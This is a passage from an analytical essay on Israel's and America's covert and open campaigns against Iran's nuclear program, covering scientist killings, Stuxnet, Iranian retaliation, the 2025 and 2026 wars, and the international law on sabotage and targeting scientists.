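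The same kind of bomb had killed Ahmadi Roshan in Tehran 33 days earlier. Stephens (2012), in *The Israel Embassy Attacks*, thought the Delhi bomber had copied the method on purpose and that Iran was probably responding to his death. But the Delhi police dated the start of the planning to January 2011, according to The Jewish Press (2012), which cites the Times of India. They held the Revolutionary Guards responsible and said an Indian journalist who worked part-time for Iran's state news agency had helped them locally. If the police were right, the planning began a year before Ahmadi Roshan was killed, so the plot was not a response to his death. It began weeks after the Tehran bombings of November 2010, which fits the police's view that Iran was avenging its scientists.

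An older grievance was the killing of Imad Mughniyeh, Hezbollah's military chief, by a car bomb in Damascus in February 2008. The Delhi attack came a day after the fourth anniversary of his death. Matthew Levitt, an American terrorism researcher writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes failed attempts to avenge Mughniyeh in Azerbaijan, Egypt and Turkey, all before Ali-Mohammadi's death in January 2010. Israeli officials told Levitt that Ali-Mohammadi's death led Iran's leaders to decide that Hezbollah would rebuild its foreign operations and that the Qods Force, the Guards' arm for operations abroad, would start mounting its own attacks. The officials thought Tehran cared less about the lost scientists than about looking too weak to protect them.

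Levitt says he checked this with American and European officials, but the account still comes mostly from Israeli sources. Israeli officials had an interest in tying Hezbollah's plots to Tehran, but much less interest in saying that killings widely blamed on Israel had put Israeli tourists in danger, so that part is easier to believe. In a later article for The Washington Institute, Levitt writes that the campaign aimed to avenge Mughniyeh, answer the attacks on the nuclear program, and convince Western governments that bombing Iran would bring terrorism worldwide.

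Some of the plots look like replies but were being prepared before the killings they seem to answer. On 12 January 2012, the day after Ahmadi Roshan died, Thai police arrested a Hezbollah operative who led them to about four tonnes of chemicals for explosives. He had rented the building a year before. That July, police in Cyprus arrested another operative after he had watched Israeli flights arrive. He told them that Hezbollah had recruited him in 2007 and first sent him to the island in 2009 to establish a cover. Both dates fall before the killings of 2010. Later in July 2012, Hezbollah bombed a bus at Burgas in Bulgaria, killing five Israelis and the driver, the deadliest attack of the series.

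Levitt counted more than 20 foiled plots by Hezbollah or the Qods Force between May 2011 and July 2012, according to CBS News' *Report raises new Iran, Hezbollah terror fears*. The killings of scientists in Iran probably added to that number and brought Iran's own agents into the attacks, but Hezbollah would have kept trying to avenge Mughniyeh anyway. The plots continued after the killings stopped. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Trends in Iranian External Assassination, Surveillance, and Abduction Plots* finds that Iran seems to have plotted more often over the decade to 2021, though nobody was killing its scientists for most of that time.

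### How Iran's cyber forces grew

*Iran's Cyber Threat* (Anderson and Sadjadpour, 2018) found little sign of hacking for the Iranian state before 2007. It dates the turning point to June 2009, when protests over a disputed presidential election spread with the help of the internet and the government used hackers against the organizers. That December, a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army took Twitter offline for several hours, half a year before anyone reported Stuxnet. Stuxnet therefore cannot have started Iran's cyber effort.

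Stuxnet probably enlarged Iran's cyber program. *Iran's Emergence as a Cyber Power*, published by the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, calls Stuxnet the "forcing function" that led Iran to formalize and expand its existing capabilities. In March 2012 Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace to defend Iran's networks and find ways into its enemies' networks. The military and the security services set up their own commands within a few years, according to The Cipher Brief's *A Second Tier Cyber Power*. Fear of protesters and fear of foreign malware were both reasons for the expansion, and nobody outside the government can say which mattered more.

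Iran probably didn't learn much technique from Stuxnet. Anderson and Sadjadpour describe teams of no more than ten people, often contractors who also did ordinary web design, whose tools improved little over a decade. They know of no Iranian attack that the country's own hackers could not have carried out. But Iran did learn that such attacks were possible and that a government could carry them out without a war.

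### Shamoon and the attacks on American banks

In April 2012 malware overwrote hard drives at Iran's oil ministry and national oil company, reportedly in an Israeli operation. On 15 August malware called Shamoon did the same to about 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. American intelligence analysts linked the two attacks in a secret memo of April 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published with *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015). They called Shamoon the first destructive cyberattack they had observed from Iran, and wrote that Iran, after the April attack, had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others".

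US officials blamed Iran at the time but gave no specific evidence, as CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)* notes. The memo is better evidence because it was not meant for the public, but it is about where Iran got the idea and doesn't explain why it chose Saudi Arabia. The hackers, calling themselves "Cutting Sword of Justice", said they were punishing the Saudi royal family for its crimes. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, traced Shamoon at least partly to the damage that sanctions had done to Iran's economy, according to International Business Times' *Shamoon disk-wiping malware resurfaces with renewed cyberattacks on Saudi Arabia*. The timing supports him, since the European Union's embargo on Iranian oil had taken full effect six weeks before the attack and Saudi Arabia was selling more oil as Iran sold less.

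In November 2016, after the nuclear deal had taken effect and Israel had suspended its sabotage, hackers used a new version of Shamoon against Saudi government bodies. Iran's rivalry with Saudi Arabia was evidently reason enough for such an attack, and it may have been in 2012 as well.

The bank attacks have a clearer link to the nuclear dispute. They were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that customers cannot reach it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians* sets out the allegations, which no court has tested. Prosecutors said that seven employees of two companies working for the Revolutionary Guards attacked 46 companies, mostly banks, on more than 176 days. The attacks began around December 2011, became almost weekly in September 2012 and ended around May 2013. At times they cut off hundreds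 of thousands of customers, and they cost the banks tens of millions of dollars, but the hackers took no customer data. One of the accused allegedly earned credit towards his military service for this work.

In the 2013 memo, NSA analysts wrote that intercepted communications showed the attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector", and that senior Iranian officials knew of them. This is the best evidence in the record about Iran's motives because it comes from what Iranians said in private. But "Western activities" could mean Stuxnet, the killings, the sanctions or all of them.

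Stuxnet was probably one of several motives for Iran's cyberattacks on American banks, and nothing published shows that the attacks would not have happened without it. The choice of banks suggests that Iran was also retaliating for financial sanctions. In December 2011, the month the attacks began, the United States passed a law to punish foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. In March 2012 SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, cut off many Iranian banks. The timing suggests a link to Stuxnet, because the attacks increased sharply in September 2012, three months after David Sanger reported that President Obama had ordered the cyberattacks on Natanz. The hackers said they were protesting against an American-made film that insulted the Prophet Muhammad, but they had started about nine months before the film became notorious.

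Anderson and Sadjadpour describe Iran's disruptive attacks as mostly restrained, with the two sides retaliating against each other only in cyberspace. Such attacks on American targets became rarer after the 2015 nuclear agreement, which suggests that the nuclear dispute was behind them. But sabotage and sanctions eased at about the same time, so the decline does not show which of the two Iran had been responding to.

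### Why Iran went to 20% in 2021

Iran had earlier enriched uranium to 20%, a step it announced in February 2010, four months before anyone reported Stuxnet. Physics Today, summarizing Barzashka's work, reports that enrichment levels rose after the worm's discovery, but this doesn't show that the worm provoked the step to 20%. Salehi said at the time that Iran would not go higher than before if the West supplied fuel for the Tehran research reactor, which needs 20% uranium. Ali-Mohammadi had died four weeks before the announcement, and nothing ties the decision to his death.

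Under the 2015 deal, Iran enriched uranium to no more than 3.67%. After the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits in stages, and on 5 January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any of them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iranian parliament orders increase in uranium enrichment*. EA WorldView points out that Iran still enriched only to 4.5% and avoided 20%.

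Fakhrizadeh was killed on 27 November 2020. By 2 December parliament had passed a law, and the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, had approved it. The law required Iran to make at least 120 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to 20%. It also required Iran to stop applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than basic safeguards do, unless the United States lifted its oil and banking sanctions within 60 days. President Rouhani opposed the bill as harmful to diplomacy. Production at 20% began on 4 January, according to The Iran Primer, and by the end of August Iran had made about 117 kilograms, almost a full year's quota.

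In an explanatory note in the IAEA's *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran's government called the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal the root cause of its new nuclear law and listed Fakhrizadeh's killing and the sabotage at Natanz as later aggravations. The government had a reason to stress sanctions, because it wrote the note nine days after Joe Biden took office and wanted him to lift them. Khalaji (2020), in *Iran's New Nuclear Law*, asked whether the law was a bargaining tactic, a weapon in domestic politics or both. Conservatives controlled parliament, Rouhani's term was ending, and a presidential election was due in June.

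The Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* says the killing "likely accelerated the legislation", which implies that a bill was already on its way. The law's nine articles of detailed targets would also have been a lot to draft in five days. The American exit was necessary, since without it Iran would have had a working agreement to protect. It was not sufficient, because Rouhani's government had kept enrichment below 20% for two and a half years afterward, and Biden's promise to return to the deal gave Iran a new reason to wait. The killing weakened those in Tehran who wanted to do so.

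### Six days in April 2021

Talks on restoring the 2015 nuclear deal had just opened in Vienna when an explosion cut the power at Natanz on 11 April 2021. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, and it began on 17 April. The law passed in December 2020 did not require enrichment that high, and President Rouhani, who had resisted 20%, publicly presented 60% as the answer to the attack. Iran may also have wanted a stronger bargaining position in Vienna, but it could have taken this step before the talks and did not.

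The damage was severe but short-lived. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, infer that Iran replaced at least half of the centrifuges installed at the time of the sabotage. Iran was feeding gas into 15 cascades of IR-1 centrifuges in May and 29 by 25 August. They estimate that its total enrichment capacity had by then reached about 11,700 separative work units a year, up from 9,300 in the spring.

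For comparison with Iran's reply, the attackers' gain can be roughly estimated at 68 days of full output at the August capacity. This assumes the explosion removed half of that capacity for all 136 days between the blast and that inspection, which overstates the loss because the recovery was gradual.

By Holdren's figures, producing about 25 kilograms of 93% enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 5,050 units of enrichment work from natural uranium. Starting from 5% material, Iran would need about 1,460 units, or 46 days at its plants' August 2021 capacity. Starting from 60%, it would need about 150 units, or five days. Enriching to 20% and then 60% therefore cut the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb by about six weeks.

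The attackers gained their two months only once, while Iran could use its shortcut for every bomb it had enough 60% enriched uranium to make. Albright and colleagues estimate that one bomb takes 40 kilograms. Iran had 10 kilograms at the end of August 2021 and about 180 by late 2024. This comparison leaves out any delay to weaponization from Fakhrizadeh's death, and Iran might have gone to 60% later for some other reason. But judged only by its effect on enrichment time, the April attack seems to have left whoever ordered it worse off.

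### What the inspectors lost

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, as the law had scheduled. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over later. The arrangement lapsed on 24 June. The cameras' memory cards and batteries were due for replacement by late August, but Iran did not let inspectors change them until a new agreement in mid-September. After the attack on the Karaj workshop, Iran returned the remains of a destroyed camera without its recording unit or storage medium.

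The attackers lost information too. Albright and colleagues note that a count of the IR-1 machines Iran took out of storage would have shown how many the April explosion had destroyed. Inspectors could not get that count because Iran was withholding the data.

Iran cut some of the inspectors' access for reasons other than sabotage. The law required the February cut only if sanctions were not lifted, and in June 2022 Iran took down 27 cameras after the IAEA's governing board censured it for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. But sabotage gave Iran a security argument for secrecy. At Karaj, it suggested that the cameras had helped the attackers.

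### Did the campaign prevent a war or a settlement?

Defenders of the covert campaign can argue that it held off open war. Israeli leaders seriously considered bombing Iran's plants around 2010 to 2012 but did not. Iran's replies were mostly small and often incompetent, and the two sides traded low-level attacks, as Stephens predicted in 2012. Sanctions and negotiation then had time to produce the 2015 deal. But Israel had other reasons to hold back, above all American opposition to a raid. An Israeli air strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus during the war in Gaza triggered the open attacks between Israel and Iran in 2024, so those attacks are weak evidence about the effects of sabotage either way.

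Critics answer that the campaign made a settlement harder and taught Iran to hide its nuclear work. Their case is stronger for 2020 and 2021, when parliament took the decision away from a president who wanted a deal, Iran moved centrifuge assembly under a mountain, and the Vienna talks never restored the agreement. The talks were also hindered by Iran's demand for guarantees that no American president could give, and by a new government after the June 2021 election that was in less of a hurry than Rouhani's.

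Iran responded differently in the two periods largely because in the second it had concessions it could withdraw. In 2010 it was under no nuclear deal and had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, so it retaliated with attacks in Delhi and on American banks. In 2020 it still accepted limits and inspections that its enemies valued, and ending them was easier and safer than bombing anyone. Any later agreement would have had to start with a count of the centrifuges Iran had built since February 2021, which nobody outside the country had.

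## What the open wars of 2025 and 2026 show about the covert campaign

Israel attacked Iran openly on 13 June 2025. In the first hours it killed nine senior nuclear scientists, almost as many as the ten that Jordan and Whitlark count in all the years before. Its military announced the killings on the social network X.

### How Israel killed the scientists

Israel's open attack on Iran drew heavily on the spying behind its covert campaign. Israeli planners called the killing of Iran's nuclear scientists Operation Narnia. According to a Washington Post account in Jewish World Review, analysts listed the 100 most important nuclear scientists in Iran, cut the list to about a dozen, and compiled files on each man's work, movements and home from material that Israeli spies had collected over decades. To Vima's *Inside Operation Narnia, the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn't Pull Off*, a Wall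 Street Journal report, says nine scientists died almost simultaneously at their homes in Tehran. Survivors might have scattered if the attack had been slower, according to Straight Arrow News' *Israel's 'Operation Narnia' to strike Iran was years in the making*. Ynet's *Operation Narnia* adds that Israel had more than 100 agents on standby and staged a rift with Washington as a deception.

Israel had little reason left to deny the killings, since nobody could mistake air raids on Natanz for an accident. Claiming the killings publicly also warned the surviving scientists.

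Air strikes on homes hurt far more bystanders than the earlier attacks had. One strike on 13 June missed the explosives expert Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber but killed his 17-year-old son, and another killed Seddighi Saber days later, according to an AP report in Dawn. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties from the strikes on scientists. The Jerusalem Post reports all 71 as deaths, though "casualties" usually includes the wounded. The Jerusalem Post also reports that one strike killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby.

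### Who died, and what they knew

The reported number of scientists killed rose over time. Reuters counted at least 14 within days, according to TRT World's *Who are the top Iranian military officials and nuclear scientists killed*. The Israeli military later named 11. On 15 July the Institute for Science and International Security put the total at 19, adding eight names from Iranian media. A later Telegraph report, which the Bosnian newspaper Avaz summarized, put the number at more than 30.

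The eleven named men are the best evidence of what Iran lost. Nine had worked on AMAD, the weapons program that Iran closed in 2003, and six had been senior managers at its successor, SPND. Several had more than one specialty. Six were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once. Four knew about the neutron source that starts the chain reaction, four about the instruments used in tests, and at least three about the kind of simulation that fast16 corrupted. Only two had worked on centrifuges, and only on the theory. Killing them could slow weaponization but would do little to slow enrichment, which the bombs were meant to stop.

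The Institute found no link between any of the other eight and AMAD or SPND. One designed antennas, one was the wife of a man on the military's list, and one was a young AI researcher who died after a building opposite his home exploded. A fourth, Ali Bekai Karimi, has almost the same name as Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, whom the military had already named, so the Institute may have counted one man twice. The number of weapons scientists who died that June is probably closer to 11 than to 20, and the figure of more than 30 is not reliable without a list of names.

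It is unclear what share of Iran's experts the eleven people killed were. The Irregular Warfare Initiative commentary says Israeli intelligence had concluded that possibly fewer than 40 people held the combined knowledge needed to build a weapon. If there were close to 40, more than two dozen survived the June war, even if all eleven belonged to the group. The same commentary later puts the knowledge in "perhaps a dozen minds", in which case Israel may have killed nearly everyone who had it. Outsiders can't check either figure.

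Officials on both sides gave estimates that suited them. Israel's ambassador to France told AP that the scientists' deaths had set the program back "by quite a number of years", according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*. An Iranian official said hundreds could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, said his colleagues could be replaced but the loss had left a gap that would take time to fill. His statement is the most believable because it was awkward for an Iranian official to make.

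The Institute expects a slower recovery than after the killings of 2010 to 2012. Israel killed more people this time, destroyed a copy of the weapons archive, and threatened a much larger group of scientists. It also offered money and safety to Iranians who reported secret nuclear work, so anyone who joins such a project now has to worry about being reported by colleagues as well as being bombed.

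### The wider targets of 2026

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a second air campaign by killing Iran's leaders. A strike on a meeting in Tehran killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei in the first hour. The defense minister, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and the chief of the armed forces died the same day, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). The last two had held their posts only since June 2025, when Israel killed their predecessors. Iran replaced them again, Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader, and the country kept fighting until the two sides agreed to halt the war in June 2026.

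The attackers also killed people further down the ranks of the nuclear program. *Before winding down the war*, a CNN report by Salem and Shalev (2026), describes the deaths of SPND's chairman, its research chief Ali Fouladvand, and Mohammad Reza Kia, a young scientist who was a doctoral student until 2017 and about whom little else is known. An Israeli security source told CNN that the targets included laboratories, libraries, archives and the people who might replace the dead, as well as steel plants that could later help Iran rebuild. Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) quotes a ministry estimate of about $1.9 billion in damage to universities and research centers. Iran's government has an interest in a high number, and the estimate covers far more than nuclear work.

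Israel killed junior scientists nine months after the killings of June 2025, which suggests that its planners expected the program to recover. It would have had less reason to do so if it had believed that the June killings had removed the essential knowledge, though it may simply have taken an opportunity that the war offered.

### How Iran adapted

Between the two wars Iran hid its surviving scientists. An Iranian official told the Telegraph that most had left their homes for safe houses in Tehran or villas on the northern coast, according to Avaz. Several agencies now shared the job of guarding them, which a single Revolutionary Guards unit had done before. Officials asked each scientist whether he still trusted his bodyguards, and some said no and got new ones.

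Those who taught also gave up their university posts to people outside the nuclear program. This reversed a policy dating from 2003, when AMAD's leaders decided to move part of their work into the open. According to the Institute, university research gave them cover and a supply of recruits. Ten of the eleven men Israel named in 2025 had held university posts, which also made them easier to find. Hiding the survivors makes them safer but separates them from the students who would need to learn from their experience.

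Israeli experts told the Telegraph that every key scientist had at least one deputy and they worked in groups of two or three. If Iran had set this up before June 2025, the killings set it back less than the list of names suggests. If it did so afterwards, many of the deputies must be new to the work. Deputies are also additional targets for an attacker, and the Israeli source's remark about replacements in 2026 suggests that Israel saw them that way.

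Iran also looked for informants. It hanged Roozbeh Vadi, a scientist at one of its most important nuclear sites, after convicting him of passing information about his colleagues to Israel. The verdict proves little, because Iranian interrogators have tortured an innocent man into confessing to earlier killings, but the execution left Iran with one fewer scientist whether or not Vadi was guilty.

In July 2026 the Mossad announced that it had stopped a plot by Iran's intelligence ministry to send foreigners into Israel to assassinate senior figures (Eichner, 2026, *Mossad exposes Iran's plot to infiltrate hit squads and assassinate Israeli leaders*, Ynet). The ministry had allegedly worked through two criminals living in Iran, who hired a man in France to recruit the team. France expelled him, according to the Mossad, which also named four Iranian officers. This is one side's account. Even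 if it is accurate, Iran had lost its supreme leader and much of its high command by then, so nobody can attribute the plot to the deaths of scientists in particular.

### Where the program stood in late November 2026

Before the June 2025 attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Albright and colleagues estimate that this is enough for 11 bombs. No inspector has verified the stock since. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, spoke of a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

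Iran also has an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. It declared the plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan, but Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the IAEA told its members it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Even a small plant could matter, because 60% uranium needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

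Some evidence suggests that Iran's nuclear program has stopped. The Irregular Warfare Initiative commentary notes that Iran's foreign minister admitted in November 2025 that the country could no longer enrich uranium. Grossi told the UN Security Council in late October 2026 that his agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at any site damaged in either war, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site. But his inspectors have not visited any of those sites, and his statement doesn't cover sites that were not bombed or that the agency cannot find. In November the Institute reported fast construction at a fortified mountain site some 60 kilometers from both Isfahan and Natanz, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The site may be for missiles, though the Institute would not rule out nuclear work.

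In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaking its inspection obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Since February, inspectors have been able to work only at the Bushehr power station. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, refused to allow any inspections until the IAEA condemned the attacks. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and has asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. The complaint is convenient for Iran, but its nuclear sites have been bombed twice, so it has reason to worry about who sees a list of what survived.

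Nicole Grajewski, a scholar of Iran's program at Sciences Po in Paris, told CNN that Iran could build a weapon from the stock within one to two years of the war's end if it chose a gun-type bomb. This simple design fires one piece of uranium into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did. It needs more than twice as much uranium as an implosion bomb, but Iran has enough for several. It needs none of the precisely timed explosives that six of the eleven dead specialized in. The killings may therefore have made an implosion bomb much harder to build but a gun-type bomb only slightly harder.

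### Did sabotage buy time for force?

Supporters of the covert campaign can point out that Iran had no bomb in June 2025, and that Israel was by then much better placed to attack than in 2012 because it had badly weakened Iran's allies in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria. An Israeli air force general who helped plan the killings of scientists said there was finally an "operational opportunity to do it". The spying behind the earlier sabotage supplied the scientists' names and addresses. On this view, sabotage only had to delay an Iranian bomb until Israel could attack the program.

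Sabotage seems to have delayed Iran's nuclear program by much less than the 13 years between the last of the early killings and the war. Even generous estimates of the delay from Stuxnet and the Natanz explosion of April 2021 come to months. The 2015 agreement held enrichment back for longer. If American intelligence agencies were right that Iran was not trying to build a weapon, its own restraint was the main reason it had none.

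Iran also used the time to enrich uranium and build underground. It had no uranium enriched to 60% in 2012 and about 440 kilograms by June 2025. After the sabotage of July 2020, it began an underground centrifuge site at Pickaxe Mountain that may be deeper than Fordow. Nobody had bombed the site when the Irregular Warfare Initiative commentary appeared, after the 2026 campaign had begun. In this respect, covert attacks made the later open ones less effective.

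Critics who go further and say that sabotage failed, since Israel and the United States thought they had to use force twice, are applying too strict a test, because bombing fails it too. President Trump said the strikes of June 2025 had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites, but early intelligence assessments suggested a setback of only months, according to Davenport (2025) in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. Eight months later he gave Iran's nuclear ambitions as a main reason for going to war again.

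A decision to use force also does not show that nothing else would have worked. Iran's foreign minister said his government had offered, in talks just before the second war, to dilute its uranium enriched to 60%. If Iran had done so and let inspectors watch, this would have dealt with the material that two bombing campaigns have left unaccounted for.

### Did sabotage lead to the wars?

Sabotage probably helped create the danger that the attackers gave as their reason for war. Iran built its stock of 60% enriched uranium largely in response to the Natanz explosion, and without that stock Israel would have had a weaker case for attacking in 2025. Inspectors also lost access after 2021, which Iran justified partly by citing sabotage, and other governments were left to guess how many centrifuges Iran had.

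But four years passed between the explosion and the war. During those years, Hamas attacked Israel, Israel fought Iran's allies across the region, and in 2024 Israel and Iran struck each other's territory directly. These events explain the war's timing much better than anything that happened at Natanz. The American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement in 2018 might eventually have led Iran to enrich uranium to 60% even without sabotage. Covert action was at most a contributing cause of the war, and nobody can say whether Israel would have attacked without it.

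The program's outcome won't settle the argument either. If Iran tests a bomb in 2028, critics will say that 20 years of attacks drove it to do so, and defenders will say that the attacks kept it from testing one in 2012. If Iran never builds a bomb, defenders will credit the attacks, and critics will say that it had never decided to build one. The witnesses and records that could help show who is right are disappearing. Braut-Hegghammer could reassess the raid on Osirak because Iraqi sources became available after Saddam's defeat. In Iran, the strikes killed many of the scientists who could have said how much time they lost to Stuxnet or to Fakhrizadeh's death, and destroyed at least one copy of their files.

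## What law, theory and crisis games say about escalation

Iran's recent history cannot show what would have happened if its enemies had bombed it earlier or left it alone. More general research exists on deniable attacks. Lawyers have studied what responses the law allows, while political scientists and designers of crisis games have studied how states are likely to respond.

### When sabotage counts as force

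The United Nations Charter sets two thresholds. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself with force if it suffers an "armed attack". In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. A state can therefore suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to use force in response.

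NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia invited lawyers to work out how these rules apply to computers. The Tallinn Manual (2013), which they wrote, proposes comparing a cyberattack's scale and effects with those of an ordinary attack. By this test, a cyberattack that injures people or damages property is a use of force, and Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, clearly qualifies. Michael Schmitt, who led the group, told The Washington Times (2013) that its members agreed unanimously on this but disagreed about whether the damage was severe enough for an armed attack. Those who thought it was allowed for one defense, that the attackers were forestalling an Iranian attack. That defense looks weak, because in 2009 Iran had no bomb and showed no sign of hurrying to make one.

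If Stuxnet was an armed attack, Iran could lawfully have responded with necessary and proportionate force. If it was only a use of force, Iran could have taken countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, taken to make the attacker stop. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that countermeasures could not involve force and had to end when the attack ended. The victim must also normally call on the attacker to stop, which means naming it and having evidence. Deniability makes this harder, so it protects the attacker legally as well as politically.

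The United States does not recognize a gap between the two thresholds. Since the 1980s it has held that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense. By that standard, if the Tallinn lawyers were right about Stuxnet, Iran had a right to use force against the United States. American officials would presumably reply that the operation was lawful, but they have never acknowledged it, so they have not had to explain why.

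For less clear cases, the lawyers listed eight factors that governments are likely to consider, including how severe the harm is, how soon it appears, how directly it follows from the attack and how easy it is to measure. Severity counts most. The others tend to favor a saboteur, because harm that builds up slowly and resembles bad workmanship is neither immediate nor easy to measure. This would have made little difference to Stuxnet, which caused physical damage, but it makes fast16 hard to classify. Fast16 spoiled calculations and broke nothing, so it was probably not a use of force. It might still have been illegal intervention, which means coercing a state over something it is free to decide. But the attackers could answer that Iran gave up the right to build a bomb when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

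The group also agreed that a series of small, related attacks can add up to an armed attack if the same state, or states acting together, carried them out. Iran could have argued that Stuxnet and the killings of 2010 to 2012 formed a single campaign, but it would have needed convincing evidence of who was behind each attack, and it had little beyond suspicion and confessions.

### Killing a scientist in peace and in war

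The law on killing scientists depends on whether the two states are at war. In peacetime, human rights law applies, and it allows such a killing only if it is strictly necessary to stop an imminent threat to life. Henning Büttner, a German legal researcher, examined Fakhrizadeh's death in Völkerrechtsblog's *One man’s martyr is another man’s malignant nuclear missile designer*, assuming for the sake of argument that a foreign state was responsible. He found no indication that Iran was close to completing a weapon. Agnes Callamard, then the UN's expert on unlawful executions, also said such killings violate human rights law and the UN Charter, according to Israel National News.

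One obstacle is that the main human rights treaty protects people under a state's jurisdiction, and Fakhrizadeh was in Iran when someone abroad fired the gun. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted jurisdiction narrowly in such cases. Büttner prefers a British court's view that killing a person is itself "the ultimate exercise of physical control". That seems more sensible, because under the narrow reading, a victim would have less protection the farther away his killer stood.

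Some lawyers think killing one person is too small an act to count as a use of force between states. Büttner disagrees in this case, because the attackers were trying to change Iran's policy by killing an official. But he doubts that one death amounts to an armed attack, so Iran had no right to reply with force. A strike purely for revenge would have been illegal anyway. Iran instead increased enrichment and reduced inspections, which did not require a right of self-defense.

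Different rules apply in war. Israel's air strikes on Iran in October 2024 started an armed conflict, according to the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict*. Lawyers can dispute whether that conflict had ended by June 2025, because a conflict legally lasts until renewed fighting is unlikely. But the laws of war applied from the first Israeli strike on 13 June at the latest, as Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann point out in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025).

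Those laws allow an army to attack enemy soldiers at any time. A scientist who is not a member of the armed forces is a civilian, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An influential 2009 interpretation by the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill people or destroy things that the law protects. The harm must follow from the act in a single causal step. The act must also be meant to help one side at the other's expense. Weapons research normally fails the second condition, because somebody else must build the weapon and decide to use it. For the same reason, workers in an ammunition factory are not lawful targets on their way to work.

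Schmitt, who took part in the Red Cross's discussions, makes the contrary case in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He writes that the Red Cross held in those discussions that assembling a roadside bomb, unlike planting one, did not directly cause harm. The experts with military experience rejected this, since such bombs were then causing more coalition casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan than any other weapon. Schmitt's own test is whether a person's work is indispensable to using force against the enemy.

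Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, suggested in 1989 that a useful rule of thumb was whether the state would excuse a man from military service because his civilian job was worth more to the war. The Red Cross noted that some of its experts doubted that civilian protection could hold in extreme cases, such as that of nuclear scientists in the Second World War.

Schmitt argues that a nuclear weapon harms the enemy's operations even if nobody uses it, because the enemy must avoid anything that might provoke its use. He leans towards considering the killings of June 2025 lawful, though he says he lacks the facts to be sure. A writer in the legal journal JUSTICE is more definite and treats scientists at SPND, Iran's defense research organization, as direct participants in hostilities. Dumont and Budelmann call the American position a minority one and conclude that deliberately killing the scientists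 was a war crime.

They have the better argument on the general rule. If making the enemy more cautious counts as direct harm, any scientist important to a nuclear deterrent is a target, including those who maintain the arsenal Israel is widely assumed to have. Schmitt's argument is most persuasive for a program that is about to produce a weapon. He cites press reports that Iran could have assembled one within weeks, but American intelligence agencies had long doubted that it was trying to. Even on his view, an army cannot lawfully target people with no role in the weapons work, such as the antenna designer and the scientist's wife who died that June. Their deaths could be lawful only as unintended harm that was not excessive.

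Tobey expects leaders to override legal and ethical objections if they believe their country's existence is at stake. If that is right, the law affects what allies will support and what the victim can justify more than it affects the decision to attack.

### Why both sides may keep quiet

States sometimes hide a rival's secret attack as carefully as the rival does. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson attributes this to a shared fear of escalation. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, he argues that secrecy keeps an operation out of sight of hawks at home who would demand more, and shows the other side that the operation will stay limited.

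Carson's clearest example is the Korean War, when Soviet and American pilots fought each other in the air and both governments knew but neither said so publicly. He calls this "collusion", by which he means mostly tacit cooperation, without any agreement, according to Lawfare. A state that hides its role accepts limits on how hard it can fight, according to Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, and the rival can see this as a sign of restraint. If the rival then says nothing, it avoids committing itself to a confrontation. Carson does not claim that this is the main reason for all secrecy in war.

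Iran's response to Stuxnet partly fits this account. It admitted only minor trouble and claimed to have stopped the worm before it did harm. But a government embarrassed by poor security would have said the same thing, so these statements are weak evidence that Iran was trying to avoid a war.

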